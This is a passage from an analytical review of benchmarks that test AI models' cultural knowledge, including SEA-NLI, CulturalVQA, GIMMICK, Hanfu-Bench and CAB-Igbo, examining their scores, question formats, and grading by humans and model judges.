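| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 86.5% | 89.5% | 89.1% |
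| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 84.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 77.0% | 79.0% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1, reasoning | 75.1% | 76.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 71.2% | 70.1% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |

Reasoning models scored 80.8% overall and did almost as well in local languages as in English, but that score is the average of only three models, all from Google. The researchers put DeepSeek's reasoning model in a separate group of models that anyone can download, and including it would lower the average to 79.4%. The benefit of reasoning is also uncertain, since it raised the score of Gemini 3 Flash by nearly three points but lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by more than four.

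Downloadable models scored an average of 6.8 points lower on multiple choice in the local language than in English, compared with 1.3 points lower for the three Google reasoning models. Scores also differed widely between countries. On the Ethiopian questions, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning scored 87.5%, Claude Opus 4.5 67% and GPT-5 Chat 50%. The paper's appendix labels these as local-language scores, but they probably combine English and local-language results, because the appendix figures average out to the midpoint between the two multiple-choice results.

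"How many" questions were the hardest. Average accuracy across all the models was 38% on both the wedding gifts question and a question about which materials don't belong in a traditional object, compared with 85% on a question about what determines a feature of a traditional garment. Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the difficulty to obscure facts combined with exact counting. A simpler reason may be that each of these questions contains four smaller ones. A model that judged each gift correctly 80% of the time would get all four right only 41% of the time, so a wrong total doesn't show that a model knows little about weddings.

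The researchers also counted how often a model judged both statements in a true/false pair correctly, and suggest that the lower scores expose shallow answering. Reasoning models' accuracy fell from 78% on single statements to 62% on pairs, which is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. The downloadable models' accuracy fell from 57% to 18%, well below the 25% that random guessing would give, so they must often have given the same answer to both statements.

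### Drawing an inference from a cultural detail

*SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses cultural knowledge without being asked for it, as a reader who knows the culture would. It uses natural language inference, a standard task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral).

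In one example, the first sentence has Dan buying a Golden Pillow from a Thai fruit stall, and the second has him buying a bedding item. The answer is contradiction, because Golden Pillow is a variety of durian, a large spiky fruit. The question is clever, although "fruit stall" gives a strong hint to someone who has never heard of the variety.

The benchmark has 2,160 sentence pairs about eight Southeast Asian countries, in English and a regional language. The topics came from Wikipedia, and GPT-5.2 wrote the sentences. The researchers ran two simple programs with little or no knowledge of the region and selected for pairs that these programs got wrong. If the programs got a pair right, GPT-5.2 rewrote it, for up to four rounds in all. The rewritten pairs form a hard set of 717, and the other 1,443 form the normal set. Native speakers checked all the pairs and changed about 9% of the labels.

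The scores are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and can be read roughly like percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Normal, regional language | Normal, English | Hard, regional language | Hard, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91 | 90 | 82 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90 | 89 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 91 | 78 | 82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87 | 87 | 77 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 81 | 32 | 64 |

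On SEA-NLI's hard set, cuisine, landmarks and musical instruments were among the easiest categories, with average scores of about 72 to 78, while languages and science and technology averaged between 58 and 62. Chomphooyod and colleagues infer that models struggle with topics that need more detailed knowledge. But "science and technology" includes Singtel, a telecoms company, and Kompas, an Indonesian newspaper, so its low score concerns brands and businesses more than traditions. SEA-NLI has no category for rituals.

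The researchers blame most of the errors on missing regional knowledge, but the hard-set results give some reasons to doubt this. When they told Gemma 3 which culture a pair came from and gave it a summary of the relevant concept, its regional-language score rose from 87.2 to 90.0 on the normal set, but only from 76.9 to 77.6 on the hard set. If missing facts were the main problem, supplying them should have helped more. Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, also did oddly well on the hard set in English, beating both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash.

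Some labels are debatable. In one hard pair, a customer at a Thai street cart asks for extra crunchy greens and ginger with grilled food, and the second sentence replaces "crunchy greens" with "cabbage". The reference answer is entailment, presumably because cabbage is the usual accompaniment. A strict reader could choose neutral, since other greens are crunchy too. Selecting pairs that simple programs get wrong tends to collect debatable cases like this along with the culturally difficult ones.

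The models' mistakes fit this explanation. In English, one model adapted for Southeast Asia labelled 145 contradictions as neutral, far more than any other type of error. When the researchers prompted it to reason first, the number rose to 214. The model may have lacked knowledge of the customs, or it may have applied a stricter definition of contradiction than the annotators did.

### The honggaitou in five designs

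The differences are easier to see with one object. The questions in this table are invented.

| Design | Question | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fact completion (FMLAMA) | A honggaitou is made of ___ | The model links the name to cloth, or guesses that most garments are cloth |
| Everyday question (BLEnD) | What do brides in China traditionally wear on their heads? | The model can produce an answer that at least one local person gave |
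| Separate true/false options (CulturalBench-Hard) | Who lifts off the honggaitou? The groom, the bride's mother, a priest or a guest? | The model accepts the groom and rejects the other three |
| Reasoning (Macaron) | How many of these four garments suit a traditional Chinese bride? | The model probably knows all four garments and can count |
| Inference (SEA-NLI) | Mei sat still until somebody lifted off her honggaitou. Was she getting married? | The model can apply what it knows about the object to a new situation |

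The inference question comes closest to testing what the honggaitou is for, because the model has to supply the link to weddings itself. It works only if the rest of the sentence contains no other clues. If the first sentence said that the groom lifted off the honggaitou, a model could answer correctly without having learned the word. The answer to the everyday question is harder to guess, but a model could answer "a red veil" without having learned anything else about it. None of the five questions covers why the cloth is red or what the custom means to the people who follow it.

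Some wrong answers are also easier to diagnose than others. A wrong answer to the true/false question at least shows which statement the model misjudged. A wrong total in the reasoning question could come from a mistake about any of the four garments or from miscounting. An answer marked wrong in the everyday question might be a good one that none of the five annotators thought of.

### How recent the scores are

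The FMLAMA, original BLEnD and CulturalBench results are out of date, since newer models have long since replaced their best models, Llama 3, GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4.1, the baseline in the extended BLEnD, is also old. Macaron and SEA-NLI tested much more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger ones since.

CulturalBench-Easy could show little about those newer models, since o1 already scored within three points of the human baseline. That baseline may be too high, because if it comes from the same five people whose votes set the reference answers, it could hardly have fallen much below 80%. Macaron could show more, especially with its questions about countries such as Ethiopia, where recent models differed by more than 35 points. A very high score on the original BLEnD would be hard to interpret, because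 a newer model could have been trained on both the questions and the answers.

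## Questions about pictures of garments, dishes and ceremonies

A text question about the honggaitou, the red cloth that covers a bride's head at a Han Chinese wedding, has to name or describe it, which gives the model some help. With a picture of a seated woman wearing one, the question can simply be who will lift the cloth off. To answer from knowledge, the model has to make out the cloth, recognise it as a honggaitou and know what happens at the wedding. A wrong answer doesn't show which of these steps failed.

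### Seeing, naming and knowing

Yadav and colleagues recommend a scale from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, which runs from describing what is in a picture, through recognising familiar symbols, to interpreting what they reveal about a culture. One of their examples is a photograph of a hand with the thumb and forefinger in a ring. A model could describe the hand accurately but still get the meaning wrong, because the gesture means "OK" in the United States but is deeply offensive in Turkey and Brazil.

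Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, describe a way to tell some of these failures apart. They showed a model a picture and asked whether it was, for example, a pale tussock moth, then asked the same about three wrong names for similar things. The model passed only if it answered yes to the right name and no to the other three. If it passed but got a factual question wrong, such as where the moth comes from, they asked again with the name in the question. A correct answer then meant that the model had the fact but hadn't retrieved it from the picture.

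One study tested four fairly small open models on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings. The models failed to recognise between 9% and 23% of the subjects. In about 37% of cases, they recognised the subject but got the fact wrong even when given the name. In another 14% to 21%, they got the fact right only when given the name. Missing knowledge was therefore usually the most common failure.

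The test didn't include dishes, garments or rituals, where the proportions could be quite different. Accepting a name is also easier than producing it, so a model could pass by agreeing to "honggaitou" when it would never have come up with the word. Still, the method would be easy to apply to cultural pictures, since it needs only a few extra questions per picture.

### Photographs from the web

*Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) takes the pictures for its CulturalVQA benchmark from the web pages that CANDLE's statements came from. A program removed banners, tiny images, logos and pictures that didn't seem to fit the statement. Annotators from the relevant country then skipped another fifth of the pictures as irrelevant or unfamiliar.

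The annotators wrote questions that people from their culture could answer easily but outsiders couldn't, and that nobody could answer without the picture. They kept the answers short and used local names where these existed, such as "naan" instead of "Indian bread". They produced 2,378 questions about food, drink, clothing, rituals and traditions in 11 countries.

The researchers first tried having GPT-4 write the questions. GPT-4 scored over 90% on its own questions for India, Germany and Poland, because they required only a rough look at the picture.

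In the final version, models answer in their own words and GPT-4 judges whether the answer matches the annotators'. GPT-4 agreed with people on 73% to 79% of answers, depending on the model, so differences of a few points mean little. The table gives the 2024 scores of GPT-4o, the best model overall, and InternVL 1.5, the best open model.

| Country | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 76% | 53% |
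| Canada | 72% | 68% |
| India | 70% | 54% |
| United States | 67% | 71% |
| China | 65% | 53% |
| Germany | 62% | 49% |
| Turkey | 60% | 41% |
| Iran | 57% | 30% |
| Ethiopia | 56% | 27% |
| Rwanda | 46% | 29% |
| Nigeria | 43% | 34% |

GPT-4o scored 67% to 72% on the two North American countries and 43% to 56% on the three African ones. Both models are now outdated, but even in 2024 GPT-4o did best on Brazil, and worse on Germany than on India or China, so the gap didn't simply separate Western countries from the rest. The Brazilian questions may have been easier. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on them when Awal and colleagues gave it only the question and the names that Google Lens, an image search tool, suggested for the picture. On the benchmark as a whole, this method scored far lower than showing the model the picture.

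The researchers set a human baseline by grading each person's answer against the others, using only questions with at least three answers. People scored over 80% on Iran, 62% on Nigeria and 56% on Rwanda. GPT-4o scored 11 points higher on Iran than on Rwanda, but it trailed people by more than 20 points on Iran and only about 10 on Rwanda.

Some of the low agreement came from treating a country as one culture. Asked for the local name of a drum, Nigerian annotators gave the Yoruba *ìlù*, the Igbo *igba* and the English "drums". Other disagreements came from poor questions. Asked where in Rwanda a pictured crop mostly grows, three people named three different parts of the country.

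In one of its mistakes, GPT-4o named an object instead of explaining what it signifies. When asked what the coral beads in a picture are a sign of in Nigerian culture, it answered "Coral beads". The reference answer was royalty.

GPT-4o also called a Turkish tea glass a "tulip glass" instead of a "slim-waisted glass", and Awal and colleagues say that it confused the glass with a beer glass. This example is less convincing because English speakers often describe Turkish tea glasses as tulip-shaped, and the model may have recognised it correctly.

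### Pictures from UNESCO's heritage list

Schneider, Holtermann and colleagues, in *GIMMICK*, used UNESCO's records of intangible heritage, which come with photographs, videos and descriptions. Their 2025 benchmark covers 728 practices from 144 countries and sets six tasks:

- answer a question about a photograph
- answer a question about a ten-second video clip without sound
- choose the country a practice comes from
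- choose its region of the world
- name the practice from photographs
- describe it in a short essay

GPT-4o wrote the photograph questions using UNESCO's descriptions. The researchers kept only questions whose answers appeared word for word in the description, and 18 trained annotators then selected 2,233 of them. One question asks for the title of a woman photographed in a sash at a Moroccan festival (Cherry Queen). Another asks what tool Paraguayans use to drink *terere*, a cold herbal drink. The answer is a *bombilla*, a metal or cane straw.

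The origin tasks look easiest, with average scores above 80%, but some versions include the practice's official title, which can reveal the answer. For example, one title is "Irrigators' tribunals of the Spanish Mediterranean coast", and Spain is among the four options. Models did much worse when given only photographs.

On the photograph questions, GPT-4o scored 32% for Western Europe and North America and 17% for sub-Saharan Africa. When the prompt named the country, these scores rose to 41% and 32%. GPT-4o evidently had more information about African practices than its first score suggested, but often failed to identify where a picture came from. Naming the country could also have made guessing easier, since each country has a limited number of well-known festivals.

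The main scoring rule counts an answer as correct only if it begins with the reference answer, so "Tar" is right for a picture of an Azerbaijani lute and "A tar" is wrong. Because this rule is so strict, Schneider and colleagues also had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, giving partial credit. The table shows how much the choice of scoring method affects the results.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Strict, country named | Judge score | Judge, country named |
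|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 37% | 51 | 60 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 22% | 28% | 49 | 57 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 15% | 21% | 35 | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 18% | 46 | 64 |

When the country was given, Claude ranked ninth of the 20 models by strict accuracy but first by judge score, presumably because it wrote longer answers or put a few words before the name. The strict score therefore partly measures how briefly a model replies.

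### Do models know food better than rituals?

Schneider and colleagues conclude that models know tangible culture better than intangible culture. The commercial models in their test scored 30% on food questions, 10% on festivals and 8% on rituals. Awal and colleagues found nearly the opposite, with commercial models doing better on rituals and traditions than on food and drink.

The results on clothing don't help settle the disagreement. Awal and colleagues' abstract lists clothing among the strong subjects, but GPT-4o scored only about 55% on it, compared with 63% on rituals. Clothing was InternVL's best subject, which may explain the abstract's claim. GIMMICK's breakdown covers only the ten most common subjects, and clothing ranked just below them.

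GIMMICK's food figure is also a little too high. It is the unweighted average of six regional scores, and the Latin American score, 68%, is based on only six questions. Weighting each region by its number of questions lowers food to about 26% and rituals to about 7%. Food still scores much higher than rituals, but among the other subjects, tangible ones don't always score higher than intangible ones. Musical instruments scored 28%, but tools scored 16%, the same as music, and art and dance both scored 13%.

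The kinds of question in CulturalVQA explain much of the conflict. Awal and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the questions by what they ask, and GPT-4o's scores for each kind are below.

| Subject | What the question asks | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Rituals | A celebration | 87% |
| Traditions | A celebration | 82% |
| Food | Name or type | 63% |
| Clothing | Name or type | 60% |
| Food | Associated customs | 59% |
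| Rituals | Beliefs and customs | 59% |
| Traditions | Beliefs and customs | 57% |
| Food | Taste | 43% |
| Clothing | Associated customs | 40% |

Questions about celebrations raise the scores for rituals and traditions. One shows some objects and asks which holiday season they are popular in (Christmas). GPT-4o did slightly worse on beliefs and customs than on the names of dishes, so its lead on intangible culture disappears on questions about what people believe and do.

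The subject labels are also imprecise. A question about the national anthem that goes with a flag counts as tradition. A question about when a woman would put salt in a hot drink counts as drink, though it is really about a custom.

GIMMICK includes questions about much less famous celebrations. One photograph shows people at a festival, and the model has to produce the name Fichee-Chambalaalla, the New Year of the Sidama people in Ethiopia. Few models would be able to name it, and any that spelt it slightly differently would get no credit in the breakdown by subject, which uses the strict scoring. Strict scoring probably lowers scores more for names of rare rituals than for common food words. Repeating the breakdown with the judge's scores would show the size of the difference.

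The pictures could matter too. A straw for drinking *terere* looks much the same in every photograph, while a picture of a ceremony shows one moment and may include only a crowd in costume. CulturalVQA's annotators could skip pictures they didn't recognise, which would have removed some of the most obscure scenes. This explanation is plausible, but neither benchmark tests it. CulturalVQA's ritual questions seem unlikely to have been easy for everyone, since people scored between 71% and 75% on all five subjects.

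The conflict probably comes mainly from the choice of questions, and the scoring makes it worse. Neither benchmark is good evidence for a general claim about tangible and intangible culture. Their results fit a simpler pattern, in which models recognise famous celebrations and common objects but struggle with customs and rare names.

### One garment tradition across dynasties

Most picture benchmarks compare countries, but *Hanfu-Bench* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares periods within one country, using hanfu, the traditional dress of the Han Chinese. Typical garments were robes that wrapped diagonally around the body in the Qin and Han dynasties, long silk scarves in the Tang, and the *mamian*, or horse-face skirt, in the Ming. Many young Chinese people now wear hanfu again, often in modernised versions.

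The researchers collected 1,192 images of 496 outfits from television dramas, online shops and a university hanfu club. Three annotators labelled each outfit's type, period, intended gender, sleeves, collar, front opening, lower garment and outerwear. The benchmark uses a label only if all three agreed. This rule makes the reference answers reliable but probably excludes outfits that even enthusiasts argue about.

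The first task is multiple choice. Some questions concern a single image, such as what kind of collar it shows. Others require the model to compare several images, for instance to find the outfit from after the Tang dynasty. Six people, three of whom knew hanfu well, answered 160 questions of each kind.

| | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|
| People who know hanfu | 78% | 84% |
| Doubao 1.5 | 70% | 74% |
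| GPT-4o | 66% | 67% |
| Other people | 58% | 65% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 53% | 28% |
| InternVL 2.5 | 51% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 48% | 48% |

The two commercial models, GPT-4o and ByteDance's Doubao, did better than the people without special knowledge, and the three open models did worse. One sentence in the paper mistakenly reverses this.

People did better with several images, and said in interviews that they looked for differences between the outfits. They also used earlier questions to work out later ones. A model that sees each question separately can't do that, so the comparison somewhat favours people.

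Doubao's lead over GPT-4o is less certain on the full set of multi-image questions. It scored 100% on the sleeve questions in that set, compared with 68% when it saw one image at a time. Several of its scores, unlike the other models', don't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of the stated totals, so it may have been marked on fewer questions.

Easy questions also inflate overall scores on the full set. More than a quarter of the questions ask whether an outfit is for a man or a woman, and all five models got at least 88% of these right from a single image. The open models scored between 43% and 45% on questions about an outfit's period, and the commercial ones scored between 73% and 77%.

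None of the eight labels covers when or at what ceremonies people wore an outfit, or what its decoration meant to them. A model could get full marks by recognising shapes and linking them to dynasties. Hanfu-Bench is therefore a demanding test of recognising and dating clothes, but it measures little of what a model knows about their significance.

The second task is to turn a traditional outfit into a modern one that still looks like hanfu. GPT-4o described each of 50 images and rewrote the description for modern wear, and three image generators produced new pictures from the rewritten description. Five members of a hanfu club rated the results from 1 to 5. A picture succeeded if it scored at least 3 on each of three criteria: showing clothing, suiting daily life today, and keeping hanfu elements from the original.

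Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator from 2022, had the highest success rate, at 42%. A newer version, SDXL, scored highest for keeping hanfu elements, but mostly because it changed so little. Some failures began before image generation. In one case, GPT-4o changed straight sleeves to wide, flowing cuffs when it rewrote the description, and the generator followed the new description. The success rate therefore measures the whole chain and can't show which model lacked the knowledge.

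### Choosing a picture and marking the object

A model can pick the right picture for the wrong reason, for example because a temple in the background looks Thai. *Seeing Culture* (Satar, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is designed to catch this in two stages. The model first chooses one of several pictures to answer a question. If it chooses correctly, it then has to outline the relevant object as evidence. The benchmark has 1,065 images of 138 artifacts from seven Southeast Asian countries.

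The pictures in a question always belong to the same category, so a model can't rule any out by category alone. They may come from one country, from different countries, or from a mixture. When a question describes a Thai headdress and the distractors are headdresses from other countries, a model only needs to pick the picture that looks Thai, but if the distractors are also Thai, it has to distinguish between Thai headdresses.

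Distractors from the same country as the correct picture should make a question harder for a model that recognises countries but not objects, but could make it easier for a model that knows the objects but confuses similar ones from neighbouring countries. Satar and colleagues list 3,178 questions, 1,093 of them unique, so most questions probably appear with about three different sets of pictures. Comparing a model's scores across those sets would show how much it relies on recognising the country.

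A drawback of the marking stage is that each model marks objects only in the questions it got right, so two models end up marking different pictures. A weak model that chose correctly only on the easiest pictures could get a better marking score than a strong one that also marked the hard ones.

*Rice-VL* (2025) includes a similar marking task for Southeast Asian countries. It scores how much the model's mark overlaps the correct one, applying CUNIT's similarity measure to areas instead of features. The better models were good at finding distinctive things such as batik patterns and the *chada*, a Thai headdress. They had more trouble with similar-looking objects from different cultures and with cluttered or symbolic scenes.

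A later benchmark, CMB, extends the idea to video. According to the abstract on Burak Satar's publications page, it tests whether a model can name a concept, recognise it on video and find the moment when a particular part of the event happens. Even the strongest commercial models scored below 30% when all three answers had to be right. As with CulturalBench's Hard version, this scoring makes the models look worse than they are. If errors were independent, a model that got each part right two-thirds of the time would score about 30%.

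The results for the separate parts are more informative than a single score for "cultural knowledge" would be. Naming a concept correctly helped only half of the models recognise it on video, and recognising it had little effect on whether they found the right moment.

Fourteen people also took the CMB test, and even the experts scored worse than random guessing would on concepts from a neighbouring country. Something must have misled them, perhaps a resemblance to things they knew from home.

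## Recognising an answer and explaining it: formats and grading

A model that picks the right option in a question about a custom may still be unable to explain the custom. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* tests this with CAB-Igbo, a benchmark released in October 2026. Every question has two versions. In one, the model chooses from four options, and in the other, it sees no options and has to explain the answer in two to four sentences. One question is about what a kola nut breaking into exactly five lobes means to an Igbo family.

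### The two formats in CAB-Igbo

The 296 questions cover food, festivals and religion, family, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. The researchers drew them from community sources instead of web pages and had native speakers check them. They changed or dropped any question the speakers disagreed on.

Each wrong option represents a particular kind of misunderstanding.

| Kind of distractor | What it does | Number |
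|---|---|---|
| Western default | Explains the custom through Western assumptions, such as individualism | 292 |
| Shallow description | Describes the surface of the custom and misses its meaning | 256 |
| Substitution from another ethnic group | Gives a Yoruba or Hausa custom instead | 174 |
| Pan-African generalisation | Gives a broad stereotype about Africa | 166 |

The proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke* means that people share resources among the extended family first and then within the nuclear family. The Western default option is that resources must be "strictly divided into equal individual portions", regardless of family hierarchy, for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Choosing this option is a more informative mistake than missing an ordinary quiz question.

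The researchers tested eight models. For a sample of 59 questions, a native-speaking linguist marked the explanations without knowing which model had written them. On those questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, chose the right option 97.2% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. No other model gave more than 4.5% fully correct explanations. Each percentage is based on 177 answers per model, with one set in English and two in Igbo.

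The researchers conclude that multiple choice rewards pattern matching instead of cultural reasoning. All eight models they tested are now old or fairly small, but the conclusion would matter for newer models too because it is about the format.

### What else could widen the gap

The multiple-choice questions seem to be too easy, at least in English, where seven of the eight models scored between 96% and 99.5% over the full set. The exception, GPT-OSS 20B, lost most of its marks because it used up its output limit on reasoning and returned nothing. Even Llama 3 8B Lite, a small model from 2024, scored 97%. It is unlikely to know nearly everything about Igbo funerals and kola nuts, so the options probably make many answers easy to guess. In the proverb question, for example, a careful reader who knew no Igbo could reject the option calling for absolute egalitarianism on its wording, because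 few traditional proverbs call for that. Running the test with the questions removed, as Chiu and colleagues did for CulturalBench, would show how many answers a model can guess from the options alone.

The marking of the explanations looks very strict. The linguist scored accuracy from 0 to 2, with 1 for a partly accurate or superficial answer, and had instructions to give the lower score when in doubt. The published averages imply that 170 of GPT-4o mini's 177 answers scored 0, three scored 1 and four scored 2. For Gemini, they imply 129 zeros, two ones and 46 twos. The linguist hardly used the middle score, although models that write fluently about a well-documented people would be expected to give many half-right answers. In practice, answers that lacked the expected point almost always scored 0.

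A separate score for richness of detail was identical to the accuracy score on every answer. The researchers argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, because the detail rests on a false premise. That would explain why wrong answers scored 0 on both, but not why no correct answer lost marks for detail or why no partly correct answer got full marks for it. The fourth score, for how well an answer fits the situation, also adds little. Each model's average on it is very close to half its language score plus its share of fully correct answers. The four scores therefore seem to reflect about two judgements, one on the language and one on whether the answer was right.

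Some questions may also not make sense without the answer options. One of the published examples asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death in Igbo belief. The researchers say they used the same questions in both formats, so unless they reworded this one, it referred to a list that the model wasn't given.

There is still good reason to think the gap is real, because even a second marker, a language model much more generous than the linguist, gave GPT-4o mini only about a third of the available marks for accuracy. The true gap is probably smaller than 87 against 2, but its size will stay unclear until a second person marks the same answers, which the researchers plan to have done. Gemini's lead over the other models is more certain, since the same person marked all the answers blind and by the same standard.

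### The same gap in other tests

CAB-Igbo follows the design of an earlier Malaysian benchmark, *MyCulture* (Hew, Low and colleagues, 2025). *MyCulture* has 1,326 questions in Malay about arts, dress, customs, entertainment, food and religion, each in two versions. One question gives four statements about traditional food, including that nasi lemak comes with sambal and egg and that satay comes from Thailand. In the closed version, the model picks from combinations such as "I and III". In the version that Hew and colleagues call open-ended, it has to list the correct statements itself. GPT-4o scored 67.9% on the closed version and 38.4% on the open one.

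Hew and colleagues take the drop as a sign that closed questions make models look more competent than they are. But the open version still shows the model every statement, so it tests recognition with stricter marking rather than explanation. As in CulturalBench's Hard version, a model that misjudges one statement gets the whole question wrong. In the closed version, a model could often pick the right combination if it was sure of just one or two statements.

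Scores also depend on how well a model follows formatting instructions, so they can change even when its knowledge of Malaysia doesn't. When the researchers required answers in a fixed, machine-readable format, the score of MaLLaM Small, a Malaysian model, rose from 19% to 38% on the open version. DeepSeek-V3 didn't keep to the format, and its score fell from 37% to 3%.

Family terms allow a cleaner comparison, because a term is usually right or wrong. Hindi has one word for a father's elder brother (*tau*) and another for his younger brother (*chacha*), where English has only "uncle". In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had five open models write birthday wishes and wedding invitations to such relatives in Hindi, Tamil and Korean. They also tested two of the models on the same relationships with four-option questions. GPT-OSS 120B chose the right term in 91% of the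 questions but used an accepted term in only 36% of its messages.

Some of the failures were plainly errors of knowledge or attention, as when the model addressed a maternal grandmother by the Hindi word for a paternal one, but others were not. For example, Llama 3.3 wrote all its Korean messages in the Latin alphabet, so a program that searched for Korean script marked every one as a failure. The multiple-choice version was fairly easy, since the wrong options were general family terms and not the closest relatives. Pardasani and Singh call the difference a gap between formats and don't treat the high multiple-choice score as proof that the models knew the words.

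Newer models show the pattern too. In *CulturalMenuBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 96.2% of four-option questions about dishes right, but only 72.5% of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a label matches a picture, even though guessing is more likely to succeed on those. People scored about 87% on the yes-or-no questions. With four options, a model can compare candidates and pick the least bad one, which it can't do when it has to judge a single pairing.

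There is some evidence that models hold knowledge they fail to express. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on myths from ten cultures. A probe, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity, found the right answer 79% of the time. The models chose it from ten options 67% of the time and produced it in free text 26% of the time. Because a probe learns from its own training examples, its score may somewhat overstate what the model can use. Still, a model that picks the right myth from ten options two times out of three must have learned something about it. On this evidence, a model that fails to explain a concept may still know it, just as one that chooses correctly may not understand it. *TALES* (2025) found a similar gap with stories set in India. The models correctly answered 77% of separate questions about Indian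 culture but misrepresented such knowledge in their stories.

### Thin and thick evaluation

Researchers distinguish thin evaluation, which grades a bare choice or label, from thick evaluation, which grades an explanation of what a practice means in its setting. The terms go back to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In his example of a wink, a thin description records that somebody closed one eye, while a thick description explains that it was a signal to a friend. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz took up the idea and pointed out that the same movement could also be a flirtation, a parody or a rehearsal. For the honggaitou, a model passes a thin test by picking "bridal veil" from a list, and a thick test by explaining what it means for the groom to lift it.

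Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, brought the distinction into AI testing, though for pictures. They asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to write prompts about their own cultures, such as one for a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. The participants commented on the resulting images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left it to the participants to define a "good representation". The participants judged the images on several fine-grained points, not only on accuracy, and their judgements developed as they talked.

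Qadri and colleagues also see a use for thin measures, which suit the visible facts in a picture. Their own method, thick evaluation, is slow and produces discussions that are hard to turn into a ranking of models, so later benchmarks have converted it into fixed scoring categories. This makes it practical but drops a central part of the original proposal, that members of the culture should help decide the categories.

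In *CURE*, Vo and Koyejo (2026) tested both recognition and explanation on the same 1,000 cases from each of four datasets about etiquette, customs and symbols. In the thin version, ten models only judged whether a behaviour was acceptable. In the thick version, the models also wrote an explanation or some advice, and GPT-5 scored one quality of the text for each dataset.

| Quality | What the text has to do | Range across the ten models (0 to 1) |
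|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Include every essential part of the custom | 0.40–0.55 |
| Specificity | Refer to the norm of a particular ethnic, religious or regional group | 0.39–0.58 |
| Connotation | Interpret the meaning of a symbol | 0.54–0.79 |
| Coherence | Connect the person, the situation and the custom | 0.30–0.81 |

Vo and Koyejo's comparison of yes-or-no judgements doesn't clearly support their conclusion that thin evaluation, which doesn't ask models to explain their answers, systematically overestimates cultural competence. On a measure that gives common and rare answers equal weight, the models averaged 0.74 when they had to explain their answers and 0.67 when they didn't. Ordinary accuracy, however, was usually higher without explanations.

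The evidence for overestimation is the low explanation scores, but they aren't comparable with the 75% to 82% accuracy that Vo and Koyejo report for the labels. An explanation that leaves out one essential part of a custom fails on coverage, even if everything in it is true. The low specificity scores are stronger evidence, because they suggest that models tend to describe a country's general norms when the question is about a particular group within it.

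Vo and Koyejo also argue that the four qualities are independent skills, since a model can do well on one and badly on another. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, scored lowest on coherence and connotation but not on all four qualities. However, each quality was scored on a different dataset, so differences between the datasets could also explain this pattern. Scoring all four qualities on one set of answers would show whether the skills are independent.

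### When a model marks the answers

Vo and Koyejo had three people check 400 of GPT-5's scores and found fairly close agreement, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.81. The model judge in CAB-Igbo did much worse. Its results are easy to misread without knowing how researchers calculate Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two markers would agree if each kept the same pass rate but assigned passes at random. Suppose one marker passes all ten answers to a test and another passes seven. They agree on seven answers, or 70%. Their expected agreement is also 70%, because a marker who passes everything will match any seven passes. Kappa is therefore 0. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) also reports 70% agreement and a kappa of 0.00, for two people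 who marked a model's answers to ten Japanese school mathematics questions. Kappa can be very low when one marker gives nearly every answer the same score, even if the two rarely disagree.

CAB-Igbo used weighted kappa, which treats a two-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge and graded only the other seven models' answers.

| Score, from 0 to 2 | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
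|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 60% | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Richness of detail | 60% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| Language quality | 91% | 0.83 | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Fit to the situation | 22% | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.56 |

The judge and the linguist agreed closely on language quality but hardly at all on cultural accuracy. Kappa is low partly because the linguist gave almost every answer a zero for accuracy, which left little variation for the judge to match. But the two also disagreed about the scores themselves, since the judge's average was more than ten times the linguist's. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the judge, which is plausible. Gemini could explain only about a quarter of these customs correctly itself, and the paper doesn't print the judge's marking instructions, so it isn't clear whether it was given the correct answers. However, a judge that gave credit for half-right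 answers would also have disagreed with this linguist.

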